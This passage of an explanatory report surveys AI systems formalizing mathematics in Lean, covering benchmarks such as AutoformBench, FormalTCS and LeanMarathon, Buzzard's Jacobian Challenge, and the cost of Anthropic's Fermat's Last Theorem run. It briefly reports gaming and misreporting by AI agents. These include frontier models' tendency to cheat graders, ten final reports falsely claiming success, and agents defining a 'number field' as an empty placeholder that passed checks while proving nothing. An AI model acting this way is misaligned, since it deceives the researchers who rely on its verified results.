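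Somebody has to read those 10,000 lines, or at least the definitions in them, before anyone can trust a formal proof of the conjecture. At ten seconds a line, reading all the lines would take about 28 hours, and few people know both Lean and Hodge theory well enough to do it.

The classification of finite simple groups depends on much more code. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the theorem lists them: the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups, the groups of Lie type and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. In 2026, the company Axiom announced a formal proof that uses an AI-generated Lean library called Tau Ceti. The file that states the theorem imports over 250,000 lines from more than 900 files, but only about 5,600 of those lines, or 2%, contain the definitions that determine what the statement means.

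An auditor who knows which lines to read can skip 98% of the code. But Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He wrote that the proof by Axiom's system is by far the best evidence that the statement is right.

That evidence is good at exposing definitions that leave out a group, but weak at exposing definitions that are too broad. If Tau Ceti's definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, accidentally described a different group, the real Monster would be missing from the list of finite simple groups, so the theorem would be false and no proof could exist. But if one of the 5,600 lines made a category on the list too broad, the theorem would still be true, and probably easier to prove. An auditor short of time should therefore look first for definitions that are too broad.

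The Hodge conjecture lacks even this evidence, because nobody has proved it. If an AI system produced a short Lean proof of the proposed statement, the first thing to suspect would be an error in the 10,000 lines.

### The Jacobian Challenge

Buzzard's Jacobian Challenge tests whether an AI system can build a missing definition from only a list of the properties it should have. The problem page, *Jacobian of a compact Riemann surface (Buzzard challenge)*, is part of lean-eval, a public Lean benchmark. A compact Riemann surface is a closed surface, such as a sphere or a doughnut, on which one can do calculus with complex numbers. Its genus g is its number of holes. The surface maps naturally into its Jacobian, a group that is also a smooth space of g complex dimensions. Mathematicians use Jacobians to turn questions about surfaces into easier questions about groups.

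Buzzard's file contains 24 declarations, all of which end in `sorry`. Six are definitions:

- the genus of a surface;
- the Jacobian itself;
- the map from the surface into its Jacobian;
- two maps between Jacobians, one in each direction, for every map between surfaces;
- the degree of a map between surfaces.

Seven more declarations give the Jacobian its structure, for example by making it a commutative group and a compact space. The last eleven are theorems meant to stop anyone from supplying a fake Jacobian.

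Suppose an AI system takes a shortcut and defines the Jacobian of every surface to be a single point. A point is a valid compact commutative group. But one of the theorems is that when the genus is positive, different points of the surface go to different points of the Jacobian, which is impossible if the Jacobian has only one point. The system could try to avoid this by defining every genus to be 0, but then it could not prove another theorem, that the genus is 0 exactly when the surface has the shape of a sphere.

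These theorems rule out crude fakes, but they don't uniquely determine the Jacobian. All eleven still hold if we replace the true Jacobian J with two copies of it, J × J, and the true genus g with 2g. The new "genus" is still 0 only for the sphere. J × J is still a compact commutative group, and its dimension is 2g, as the file requires. Mapping the surface into both copies at once still sends distinct points to distinct points, and the maps between Jacobians still work when applied to each copy separately.

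The standard way to exclude this is a universal property, which characterizes an object by how everything else maps to or from it. Christian Merten's algebraic version of the challenge includes one, which the problem page, *Jacobian of a smooth proper curve (Merten challenge)*, calls the "no-cheating clamp". It requires that any map from the curve to an abelian variety factor through the Jacobian in exactly one way if the map sends the chosen base point to zero. J × J fails because a map from the curve to J factors through it in at least two ways, one through each copy.

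A user named rkirov solved Buzzard's version on 11 June 2026 with several Claude models and some open-source contributions. Nothing suggests that this solution uses a fake, but comparator and the kernel would accept J × J too. A reader therefore has to check whether the code follows the recommended construction, which builds the Jacobian from integrals along paths on the surface.

Solving the challenge once also doesn't make the Jacobian available to everyone. The benchmark includes a recent *Annals* theorem on how many rational points a curve can have, and its statement needs Merten's algebraic Jacobian. The benchmark's copy of Merten's file left out four declarations that the theorem depends on, so the problem, lean-eval's *Uniformity in Mordell–Lang for curves*, includes another copy of the whole specification, with placeholders where the construction should go. If Mathlib had the definition,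 the problem could import it instead.

### How well AI systems write definitions

Most benchmarks avoid problems that depend on missing definitions. The lean-eval leaderboard, for instance, is meant for problems that people can state mostly with what Mathlib already has, plus perhaps a page of setup. This makes the problems easier to check, but a high score is little evidence of how well a system would perform on a paper on symplectic geometry.

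For *MathAtlas*, Patel, Arias and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to extract about 52,000 items from 103 graduate textbooks, including some 18,000 theorems and 10,000 definitions. They also recorded which items refer to objects that other items define. Each item therefore has a dependency depth, the length of the longest chain of definitions it depends on. The median depth is 17. The average is about 6 in books on set theory and logic, and about 50 in books on Lie algebras or quantum groups.

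Myers had guessed that modern mathematics needs more than 100 textbooks with more than 100 definitions each, and 103 real textbooks yielded about 10,000 definitions. Some of these repeat from book to book and Mathlib already has others, so the number missing from Mathlib is lower. Buzzard's figure of under 1,000 still looks small by comparison, but he counted only the headline objects.

In the experiments, a system received the text of a definition or theorem and had to write it in Lean, without proving anything. An answer counted as correct if it compiled and a second AI model judged that it meant the same as the original. The best results were low:

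| Items | Best system | Compiled | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | gpt-oss-120b | 28.5% | 16.7% |
| Theorems, examples and exercises | ReForm 8B | 19.0% | 9.8% |
| MA-Hard, about 700 items with the deepest dependencies | gpt-oss-120b | 14.6% | 2.6% |

These scores are weak evidence of what the best systems can do now. The team tested OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models and several small models trained for Lean, but no frontier models. These models also answered a prompt directly, whereas current agents compile their code, read the errors and try again.

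The judge is another weak point. On 200 human-labelled examples, it agreed with the human labels on 80% of the definitions and 75% of the statements. On MA-Hard it passed only 17.8% of the answers that compiled. If it wrongly accepts about one bad answer in five, nearly all of those passes could be mistakes.

Systems did worse on deeper items. They also got 27.9% of the definitions already in Mathlib right, compared with 16.8% of those it lacks. Patel and colleagues suggest that the models had probably seen Mathlib in training, so they may have been partly remembering its definitions. Mathlib has also grown from the bottom up, so the definitions it contains tend to be simpler. For both reasons, a system's record on existing definitions will overstate how well it writes new ones.

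These numbers are inconsistent, because an overall average must lie between the averages of its two groups, and 16.7% is below both 27.9% and 16.8%. The paper's introduction gives overall scores of 20.3% for definitions and 10.5% for statements, which differ from those in its results table. The 20.3% does lie between the two group averages, so the group comparison probably comes from the same experiment as the introduction's scores. I doubt this changes the conclusion, because the gap between the groups is large.

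Definitions scored higher than theorem statements even within one model, with gpt-oss-120b getting 16.7% of definitions right and at most 7.8% of statements. Definitions may still be the harder part. A theorem statement usually mentions several objects, and one missing object is enough to make it fail, which is probably one reason statements scored lower. MathAtlas also grades each definition only on its meaning, so a definition can count as correct even if nobody could prove a useful lemma about it.

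Min and colleagues argue that, instead of individual theorems, the field should study theory-level autoformalization, in which an AI system builds the whole library that a theorem needs, including definitions, notation, basic lemmas and tactics. In their example, Euclidean geometry, the bottom layer has points and relations such as "on the same side". Angles and triangles come next, then the lemmas and tactics that make them usable, and then theorems. The best method they knew of correctly translated 71.4% of theorem statements, given lower layers that people had already built. They wrote in April 2026 that no method attempted to build those layers.

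That has changed quickly. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues' system writes the missing definitions before it states a theorem. Agents now also routinely add definitions when a proof needs them. In *AutoformBench*, Arnal, Rammal and colleagues (2026) found new definitions in 73.3% of the solutions that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed, even though people had already written the definitions used in the theorem statements.

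Measurement is further behind. Min and colleagues knew of no benchmark for whole theories. A benchmark would need a way to tell whether a machine-written definition or statement matches a correct one, and every automatic method they reviewed has a serious drawback. Comparing the text is too strict, because the same thing can be written in many ways. Lean's built-in equality is more flexible, but it still doesn't treat m + 0 and 0 + m as the same for an arbitrary m. Asking for a proof that two statements are equivalent is far too loose, since any two true statements, such as 1 + 1 = 2 and Fermat's Last Theorem, imply each other. One compromise allows only simple, computational proofs of equivalence. Of the matches it reports, 98% are correct, but it misses more than half of the real ones.

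Human experts are also an unreliable standard for comparison. Researchers found errors in nearly a third (118 of 371) of the human-written Lean statements in ProofNet, a widely used benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, which Mathlib covers well.

### Testing a definition by proving things about it

Nobody can check a definition mechanically against a paper, so Soltani Moakhar and colleagues test it indirectly, by trying to prove standard facts about the object from it. If the definition is right, those facts should be provable. They compare this method to unit testing, where programmers run each small part of a program on cases with known answers.

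Their system, Theo, starts by listing the concepts in the main theorem that Mathlib lacks. It takes them in order, so that each definition can use the earlier ones. For each concept, one AI agent lists well-known, general facts that ought to hold, without tailoring them to the paper. Several other agents then each write a definition in Lean, translate the facts and try to prove them. A tool restores the original wording of each fact before the final check, so an agent can't pass by proving something easier.

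Theo then ranks the candidate definitions by how many of the facts the agents proved, by whether other AI models judge the definition faithful, and by length. If no candidate is good enough, it starts more attempts. It states the main theorem only after all the definitions have passed.

A proof may fail because the definition is wrong, because it is right but awkward to work with, or because the fact is too hard for the prover. For Theo's purposes, the first two problems both call for trying another definition. The test therefore also favours definitions that people can use, which a check of meaning alone would not do.

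A passed test can be even more misleading, as the definition of p-small with the wrong inequality sign shows. A natural test is whether a family that is small for some p is also small for every smaller positive p. It should be, because lowering p never increases a set's weight. The faulty definition passes because it makes every family small for every p, so it would also pass any other test that only requires showing that a family is small.

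The error shows up when the definition is tested on a family that is *not* small, such as the one whose only member is the empty set. To cover this family, C must contain the empty set, which adds 1 to the total, so the total cannot be 1/2 or less. The family is therefore not small under the right definition, but it is small under the faulty one. A good set of test facts needs examples that the definition should exclude. Theo's lemma planner looks for "well-known properties", and textbooks state many more of these about what an object does than about what fails to be one.

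Two other kinds of error can go undetected. A definition can satisfy a long, carefully chosen list of facts and still describe the wrong object, as the doubled Jacobian shows. Also, because AI agents write both the definition and the facts, a misreading of the paper can affect both. If a paper uses a familiar word in an unusual sense, the agents may define the usual object and prove the usual facts about it without detecting the mistake.

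Soltani Moakhar and colleagues report results only for Theo as a whole, so nobody can yet tell how many wrong definitions the lemma test catches by itself. The whole system did well, and it also solved all 32 problems in a random sample from PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems. Those problems come with ready-made statements, and Mathlib already has the vocabulary for them. The research papers needed more preparation. For one, on recovering a sequence of probabilities from damaged samples, Theo wrote eleven new definitions.

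The axioms that remain in the seven formal proofs show which theorems, as distinct from definitions, were out of the system's reach:

| Main subject of the paper | What the formal proof assumes |
|---|---|
| Solving many communication problems at once | Nothing |
| Placing a facility by taking medians | Nothing |
| Covers of set families (Pham) | One bound from the paper itself |
| Recovering a sequence from damaged samples | Two facts from analysis |
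| Telling apart mixtures of two bell curves | Three facts from analysis |
| Unit distances between points in the plane (OpenAI) | Two theorems from algebra and number theory |
| Covering the edges of a graph twice with cycles (OpenAI) | Three classical theorems of graph theory |

Most of these assumptions are old, and one of the graph theorems dates from 1912. A different AI system's independent formalization of OpenAI's unit-distance result assumes the same two theorems, so the gap is probably in the existing libraries rather than specific to Theo.

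Pham's paper is the exception, since its axiom is not a known result from elsewhere. Theo found a gap in the published proof: a lemma behind this bound is false as stated. The counterexample has 13 points, with a family of one three-element set and ten single points. The theorem may still be true, but it needs a different proof. Theo could find this error only because it worked from the paper's exact definitions. With a definition as loose as the faulty version of p-small, the bound would have been trivial to prove and Theo would have missed the error.

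Theo's formalizations also leave out the algorithms in two of the STOC papers, which Soltani Moakhar and colleagues left to future work. Both papers present an efficient algorithm and prove how fast it runs, and for the paper on mixtures this is the main contribution. Garg's two stalled papers that need complexity theory point to a weakness in the same area. Theoretical computer science was the largest field in OpenAI's October release, so a mature library for algorithms and complexity would probably help more of those papers than a library for almost any other subject.

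## How often does automatic formalization succeed?

Success rates from the past year range from 11% to 99%, depending mostly on how much work people had done before the AI system started. The highest rates are for competition problems that somebody had already stated in Lean, and the lowest are for new research theorems that the AI system had to state itself.

### From competitions to textbooks

Yuhuai Wu and colleagues (2022) reported an early result in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*. They asked general-purpose language models to translate competition problems from English into the formal language of Isabelle, another proof assistant. About a quarter of the translations were perfect.

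Many later tests supplied the formal statement and asked only for a proof. Two of the best known are miniF2F, with 488 high-school and olympiad problems, and the university-level PutnamBench, with 672. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* (Naskręcki, 2026) puts the best systems at about 90% on miniF2F. Scores on PutnamBench rose faster. In April 2025, when the benchmark had 658 problems, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 49 of them, or 7%. By January 2026, Aleph-Prover had solved 668 of 672.

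Scores on these older tests are a little unreliable because some of the problems are faulty. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checkers over 13 versions of five benchmarks, including miniF2F but not PutnamBench. They found 398 faults that a machine could confirm. Some statements had counterexamples, so every system loses a point on them. Others had hypotheses that contradict each other, so any system can prove them without doing the intended mathematics. Because the 13 versions overlap, the same faulty problem may be counted more than once.

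Even a flawless competition benchmark would be a poor guide to how well automatic formalization works on research, because Mathlib already defines the concepts that competition problems use. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) classes most earlier Lean benchmarks as relying on theory already in the library. Anyone formalizing a research paper often has to build the necessary theory first.

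### AutoformBench

Arnal and colleagues, a team centred on Meta, built AutoformBench to test that harder kind of work. Its 341 tasks come from 24 advanced sources, mostly MIT course notes. The team chose theorems that Mathlib doesn't directly cover, but for which it has enough related material for an AI agent to make progress in a single run.

Experts with at least a PhD wrote a Lean file for each theorem, containing its statement and the definitions it needs. A second expert then reviewed the file, as did the benchmark's creators with help from AI models. The agent receives this file with `sorry` in place of the proofs, plus the pages of the book that contain the written proof. It can edit files, search Mathlib, run snippets of Lean and compile the project, but it has no internet access. In 230 of the tasks, the agent has to fill in one proof. The other 111 have between 2 and 59, and the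 agent gets credit only if it completes all of them.

Each attempt has a budget of $200. Because many frontier models tend to cheat, the grader transfers only the agent's solution files into a fresh copy of the task. Comparator then checks the result, and a second, independently written kernel rechecks every proof that passes. The agents were fairly honest about their results. Of 2,969 final reports, ten were wrong, and all ten claimed a success that the grader rejected.

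| Model | Tasks solved, of 341 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 281 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 211 | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 201 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 181 | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 180 | 53% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 179 | 52% |
| Kimi K3 | 165 | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 152 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 150 | 44% |

All nine models solved the same 129 tasks, and 59 tasks went unsolved. Astra alone solved another 66. It missed only one task that another model solved, a theorem about elliptic curves.

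Chance had little effect on these scores. When Arnal and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini three times each on a panel of 72 tasks, each model got the same result all three times on 69 of them. Settings can have a much larger effect. Sol solved 114 tasks instead of 201 when its reasoning effort was turned down to medium, though Claude Fable 5 solved 181 at both settings they tried.

The scores also rose quickly from one model to the next. Claude Opus 4.8, released in late May, solved 150 tasks, and Opus 5, released eight weeks later, solved 211. Part of that gain came from a higher effort setting, but Opus 5 still solved 204 at the setting Opus 4.8 used. OpenAI's score rose from 201 with Sol in July to 281 with Astra eight weeks later. The newest model in the test dates from 10 September, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger ones since, so the 82% figure is probably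 already out of date.

### Field or missing theory?

Astra's results vary widely by subject. Here is a selection, with the best score among the other eight models for comparison:

| Subject of the source | Tasks | Astra | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-dimensional statistics | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Submodular functions | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Tensor categories | 13 | 13 | 5 |
| The Stacks Project (algebraic geometry) | 32 | 31 | 28 |
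| Arithmetic geometry | 26 | 20 | 16 |
| Number theory | 24 | 18 | 8 |
| Lie groups and algebras | 28 | 18 | 12 |
| Algebraic topology | 16 | 10 | 5 |
| Elliptic curves | 27 | 11 | 7 |

Arnal and colleagues conclude that success depends less on the mathematical field than on a model's ability to build the theory that the library lacks. They partly mean that no model specializes, and that whichever model is better overall tends to be better in every field. Their table is consistent with this, but some fields are harder than others for every model. The sources on elliptic curves and Lie groups supply 16% of the tasks and 43% of Astra's failures (26 of 60).

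Astra's 281 solutions provide evidence about missing theory. Excluding code that no final proof used, 94% of the lines are in supporting definitions and lemmas, and only 6% are in the proofs the task asked for. The median solution has 24 supporting declarations, and most solutions add their own definitions.

I don't think these figures settle the matter. They cover only tasks that Astra solved, so they can't show whether it failed the other 60 because the library lacked the necessary theory or because the proofs were too hard. A supporting lemma also doesn't necessarily fill a gap in the library. People break long Lean proofs into lemmas, so a difficult argument that needed no new theory could still have most of its lines outside the main proof. In the median solution, 20 of the supporting declarations are lemmas and only 3 are definitions.

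Better evidence is that the longer Astra's solution to a task was, the fewer of the nine models solved it (a correlation of −0.84). But a solution can be long either because the library lacks the theory it needs or because the argument is hard. The results in tensor categories are perhaps stronger evidence, since eight models solved between 2 and 5 of the 13 tasks and Astra solved all 13 with the same Mathlib. If a thin library were an obstacle in itself, a better model would not have made so much difference. The field probably matters mostly because it determines how much an agent has to build, and Astra can build more than the others.

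### What the agents needed

Feedback from Lean made by far the biggest difference. On the 230 tasks with a single proof, Arnal and colleagues also asked Sol and Gemini to answer in a single attempt without tools. Sol solved 6 tasks this way, compared with 163 with feedback, and Gemini solved 3, compared with 148. The low scores on MathAtlas should carry less weight for the same reason.

They then took away one tool at a time on the panel of 72 tasks:

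| Tools available | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| All tools (three runs) | 43, 44, 43 | 38, 36, 38 |
| No scratchpad for running scraps of Lean | 45 | 36 |
| No Mathlib search engine | 44 | 35 |
| No compiling of the whole project | 39 | 24 |
| Neither scratchpad nor compiling | 4 | 1 |
| Only file editing and reading | 1 | 1 |

An agent can do without the search engine, since it can search Mathlib's files directly. It can mostly manage with only one of the two ways to run Lean. With neither, it cannot tell when a proof is wrong, and it almost never succeeds.

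Removing the textbook barely changed how many tasks the models solved. Opus 5 solved 204 with the book and 200 without it, and Gemini solved 136 and 133. These runs apparently used lower effort settings than the main results. Opus did need the book for Rouché's theorem, a result about counting the zeros of a complex function, where the book's outline showed how to connect the parts of the proof. On a theorem about approximating matrices, however, Opus followed the book's argument, lost an essential condition on the rank and failed. Without the book, it found a different proof that worked.

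Arnal and colleagues attribute this to how much mathematics the models have already learned. Textbook theorems have many published proofs, and the models were probably trained on several of them. A new AI-written paper may contain the only proof of its theorem, so an agent formalizing it will probably depend far more on the paper's text.

Agents also fail because they stop before using their full budget. This happened in 1,327 of the 1,369 unsuccessful runs, while the other 42 ran out of money. When a model stopped before spending a tenth of its budget, the system normally told it to keep working, which led to 118 additional solutions, including 41 of Gemini's 179. Astra was less likely to stop early and used up its budget on 21 of its 60 failures, so a higher cap might well have raised its score.

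### What each success cost

The nine models made 3,069 runs, which cost $125,606 at the providers' public prices. Of these runs, 1,700 succeeded, and those cost an average of about $28 each. With the failed runs included, the cost per success was about $74. Nobody can tell beforehand which runs will fail.

The cost varied widely between models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved its 180 tasks for about $4,000, or $22 each. On the 129 tasks that every model solved, Astra typically cost 2.7 times as much as the cheapest model for that task, which was usually DeepSeek. Someone with a large backlog would do well to try a cheap model first and send only the tasks it fails to a more expensive one.

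Each amount covers the proof of one textbook theorem, and Astra's proofs have a median length of about 300 lines of Lean. The amounts exclude pay for the experts who wrote and checked the statements.

### When the AI system writes the statement

That expert work is the main thing AutoformBench leaves out, and it involved more than translation. One source, a book on submodular functions, contains a wrong formula. In the simplest case, the formula is min(0, c) = c − |c|. For c = −1, the left side is −1 and the right side is −2. The right side should be half as large, and the Lean statement corrects this. An agent that copied the book faithfully would have had to prove a false statement.

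Four other projects tested AI systems on formalizing statements, on writing proofs without a written argument to follow, or on both together. *FormalTCS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took one central theorem from each of 143 recent papers in theoretical computer science. *TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) drew 398 theorems from 138 papers in the same field. *LeanFlow* (Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues, 2026) used 145 statements from an existing Lean project on the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a result about sums of sets. *AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) used 771 theorems with their proofs, 700 from the library of Mizar, an older proof assistant, and the rest from a logic textbook.

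| Test | What the AI system received | What counted as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnal and colleagues | Lean statement and written proof | A proof Lean accepts | 82.4% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Wang and colleagues, proofs | Lean statement only | A proof Lean accepts, in eight tries | 28.7% (Claude Opus 5) |
| Wang and colleagues, statements | Theorem in prose, with the paper's own definitions | A Lean statement provably equivalent to the experts' version, in eight tries | 11.2% (Claude Opus 5) |
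| Milikić and colleagues | Theorem in prose and the surrounding project | The same equivalence test | 75.7% (GPT-5.5) |
| Yang and colleagues | Theorem in prose | A Lean statement that compiles and passes AI review | 55.5% |
| Jana and colleagues | Theorem and proof in prose | A complete Lean proof whose statement passes AI review, in four tries | 79.8% (Claude Opus 5 with AIProver) |

On the same equivalence test, BEq+, GPT-5.5 scored 75.7% and Opus 5 scored 11.2%. GPT-5.5 is the older model, so the difference must come from the tasks. GPT-5.5 was adding statements to the Freiman–Ruzsa project, which already had its definitions, while Opus 5 often had to write its own. The project has also been public since 2023, so GPT-5.5 may have seen some of the answers in training.

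BEq+ probably causes part of the gap. It accepts a statement only if automatic tactics can derive it from the experts' version and derive the experts' version from it. Suppose the experts define a network as a set of links, and the model defines it as a table of yes-or-no entries. Both can lead to a correct theorem, but showing that the two versions are equivalent takes a proper proof, which the tactics may not find. This problem mostly disappears when both statements use the same existing definitions. Even if BEq+ missed half of the correct statements here, the true rate would be only about 22%.

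Yang and colleagues found that 221 of their 398 theorems (56%) passed a looser check, in which two AI models had to approve each statement. One AI reviewer translated the Lean back into prose, which had to match the original, and the reviewers also looked for statements that were trivially true. Yang and colleagues call the 221 statements provisional, and AI reviewers do let errors through. The real rate for new theorems in this field is probably between 11% and 56%, which is too wide a range to be very helpful.

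The proof results are easier to compare because both benchmarks tested the same models on expert-written statements. Opus 5 solved 62% of AutoformBench's tasks and proved 28.7% of the *FormalTCS* theorems, while Sol solved 59% and proved 26.6%. Neither the models' release dates nor the statements can explain the drop, but proof length might. The experts' Lean proofs for *FormalTCS* average 1,888 lines, while Astra's solutions on AutoformBench average about 450.

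The other is that Wang and colleagues gave the models no written proof. That hardly matters for a textbook theorem, as the experiment without the book showed, but these theorems are from 2025 and 2026, and the models showed little sign of having seen them. They had to find the proof as well as write it in Lean. Finding a proof is hard even in ordinary prose. Sol found a prose proof that AI judges accepted for only 23.6% of the theorems that Yang and colleagues collected, even with five runs and ten rounds of criticism in each. That is close to the 26.6% it proved in Lean on *FormalTCS*. The two sets of theorems differ, so the similarity is weak evidence, but it suggests that much of the difficulty in *FormalTCS* is finding the proof.

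The way Wang and colleagues built their benchmark is a better model of checking an AI-written paper, because the checker already has an argument to work from. Sol broke each paper's proof into small steps and proved them in order, while experts checked every step and fixed whatever was left. This produced complete Lean proofs for all 143 papers, compared with 26.6% for Sol on its own. However, the experts had picked the papers, and the process relied on their time.

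Wang and colleagues also had Sol generate its own theorems. Of 64 such claims, 6 passed both the experts' review for novelty and value and the final proof check. Sol was much better at proving the claims that experts had approved than the theorems from the papers. Wang and colleagues suggest that models are better at proving claims they generated themselves, which would be good news for AI-written mathematics. But their system had already discarded every claim that Sol couldn't state in Lean within three rounds of corrections, so the remaining claims were bound to be easier to formalize.

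### Translating the theorem and the proof together

Jana and colleagues come closest to doing the whole job for a single theorem, which is to turn prose into a Lean statement with a complete proof. Their system, AIProver, consists of an open-weight model they trained for Lean and the software that runs it. It can work alone or as a specialist that a general coding agent calls.

| System | Compiled | Complete, with the right statement |
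|---|---|---|
| AIProver alone | 94.8% | 36.7% |
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 92.2% | 41.9% |
| Claude Code with Opus 5 and AIProver | 100% | 79.8% |

The first two systems produced output that compiled for more than nine in ten theorems, but stated the right theorem for about four in ten. All three systems would have scored nearly the same if only compiled files were counted. Jana and colleagues cite a still wider gap on another test, ShadowBench, where the best agent compiled 61.8% of research-level statements and got 11.2% right. The match with the figure from *FormalTCS* is a coincidence.

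There are two reasons to expect a rate below 79.8% on real papers. First, AI models judged whether each statement was right by comparing it with the Mizar original and the prose. Second, an AI system wrote most of that prose from finished Mizar code. The formal proofs had no gaps, so the prose has none either, while human authors skip many steps with phrases such as "it is easy to see".

It was cheap, however. The combined system cost $1.55 per attempt, so four attempts at every theorem come to about $8 per success.

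### Whole papers

Few groups have reported on formalizing complete papers without human help during the process, and those groups chose the papers themselves. Milikić and colleagues formalized two short papers. The first shows that a single triple of polynomials generates every Pythagorean triple. The second proves the Cramér–Wold theorem, which states that the probabilities of all half-spaces determine a probability distribution. As far as they know, neither theorem had a formal proof before.

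The LeanFlow system writes all the statements first and has a separate AI reviewer compare them with the paper. It then starts on the proofs, using a queue to give the model one at a time. GPT-5.5 finished both papers with or without the queue. The weaker Kimi-K2.6 finished both with the full system, but without the queue it used up its 2,000 calls on each paper and completed neither. One month of a $200 subscription covered all the GPT-5.5 experiments.

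Reviewing the statements was useful. One draft formalization of the Pythagorean paper skipped this review. It compiled, but it described the polynomials only as functions with fractions as values, whereas the paper claims that they are polynomials. Experts still confirmed the final statements by hand.

In *LeanMarathon*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried harder material from two 2026 papers that solve problems posed by Paul Erdős with help from AI. People listed seven target theorems, and agents running on GPT-5.5 did everything else. The agents proved all seven, and 258 lemmas and theorems in total, in three runs that cost $189, $257 and $624. That is about $153 per target theorem, roughly twice the average on AutoformBench.

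Much of the work went into steps that are covered only briefly in the papers. One theorem's printed proof is about 62 lines long and has no separate lemmas, but the Lean version took around 84 lemmas. A calculation described as routine in the paper took about 14 lemmas by itself. The agents also found and repaired a gap in the other paper, where the proof relies on a bound that can fail in one case.

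An earlier version of the same system had failed on that paper. After twelve days and about eight restarts, it still had 26 gaps and had proved none of the target theorems. Zhang and colleagues then let the agent that repairs the plan read the paper's proof for the first time, and stopped the proving agents from rejecting a lemma just because its proof would be long. The new version finished in about three days. They made both changes at once, so their separate effects can't be measured, but the old repair agent had been inventing theory that was not in the paper. For a new theorem, unlike the ones in AutoformBench's textbooks, access to the written proof seems to matter a great deal.

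LeanMarathon failed to formalize a third paper, OpenAI's result on unit distances in the plane. The proof depends on deep algebraic number theory that Mathlib mostly lacks, and LeanMarathon, unlike Soltani Moakhar and colleagues' system, may not assume the missing theorems as axioms. Its agents instead defined a "number field" as an empty record with placeholder values, which compiled and passed every automatic check but proved nothing. The run stalled when later steps needed an actual number field.

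## What does it cost to formalize a whole paper or a famous theorem?

A mathematician with a few $200-a-month AI subscriptions can now formalize a long research paper in about two days. Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem and used tokens worth at least $300,000, and perhaps $2 million, at list prices. Much of the difference comes from the amount of earlier mathematics the agents have to formalize before they reach the theorem.

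### Fermat's Last Theorem

Claude didn't look for a new proof. It followed a 1995 account by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor of the proof by Wiles and Taylor, which works by contradiction. Suppose aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for nonzero whole numbers a, b and c and a large prime p. These numbers define an elliptic curve, the Frey curve, with the equation y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ). The rest of the argument shows that no such curve can exist:

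- Mazur's theorem shows that a collection of symmetries attached to the curve, its mod p representation, can't be broken into smaller pieces.
- Wiles's argument shows that the curve comes from a modular form, a function of a complex variable with an unusual amount of symmetry. The argument starts at the prime 3, where the Langlands–Tunnell theorem supplies a modular form, and switches to the prime 5 when 3 doesn't work.
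- Ribet's theorem then produces a modular form of a very simple type, with weight 2 and level 2. There are no forms of that type, so there is no counterexample.

Mathlib lacked most of the objects in this argument, including modular curves, their Jacobians and Hecke algebras, so the agents had to build them. They saved some work by proving the deep theorems only in the special cases the argument needs. According to Buzzard, their main argument works only for p ≥ 17. An earlier formalization by other mathematicians covers the smaller primes.

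The run began on 7 August 2026, with dozens of Claude agents working in parallel. Tianyi Peng sometimes told them what to prioritize, but otherwise they made their own plans. They were bad at predicting how long the work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem, and they finished it that evening. On the tenth day, a step they had expected to take weeks took two hours and sixteen minutes. By the end they had proved about 30,300 theorems, and the final proof uses 29,511 of them. Anthropic counts another 533,000 small lemmas inside the proof files.

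Prove2Me made this much parallel work possible by letting an agent prove a theorem from lemmas that nobody has proved yet. Once other agents have proved all the lemmas, the platform marks the theorem as proved. An agent can therefore work on one lemma without compiling the rest of the project. But the platform never compiles the pieces together. Anthropic's team recompiled all 29,511 proofs the next morning and built them as a single project the day after. They then ran comparator and a second, independently written kernel on the result.

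Buzzard also compiled the code and ran comparator on it. He reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the proof has over 13.4 million lines and takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib on a 96-core machine.

Anthropic hasn't published the cost, but it says the agents produced about six billion output tokens, using an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1's list price was $50 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. At that price, the output alone would have cost roughly $300,000.

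Agents read far more text than they write, and Anthropic doesn't say how much these agents read. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) estimates that output made up only $14,000 of a bill of about $100,000 for formalizing a textbook with agents. If output made up the same share of Anthropic's bill, the total would be about $2.1 million, or $73 for each theorem in the final proof. That is close to AutoformBench's average of $74 per success, though partly by luck. Anthropic's own costs were presumably lower than list prices.

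Buzzard has £1 million of public money from 2024 to 2029 for his own project on Fermat's Last Theorem. He wonders whether Anthropic spent more, and it may well have. The two projects have different goals, however. For the proof itself, Buzzard promised only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s, so Anthropic's proof goes much further than his grant required. But he also promised work that Anthropic's run did not do, namely adding basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and writing a guide that lets people explore the modern proof, which takes a different route from Claude's.

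Mathematicians also learned little about Fermat's Last Theorem from the run, since Buzzard was already 99.9% sure that the proof was right. But the run showed that AI agents can formalize thousands of pages of literature in under two weeks.

### What one mathematician can do

Much smaller budgets are enough for most projects. Scott Armstrong, a mathematician at the CNRS and Sorbonne University in Paris, formalized seven theorems and papers with collaborators in two to three weeks. Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, gives these figures for five of them:

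| Project | Time | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem | About 48 hours | 414,000 |
| Two other theorems on the Navier–Stokes equations | About 48 hours | 208,000 |
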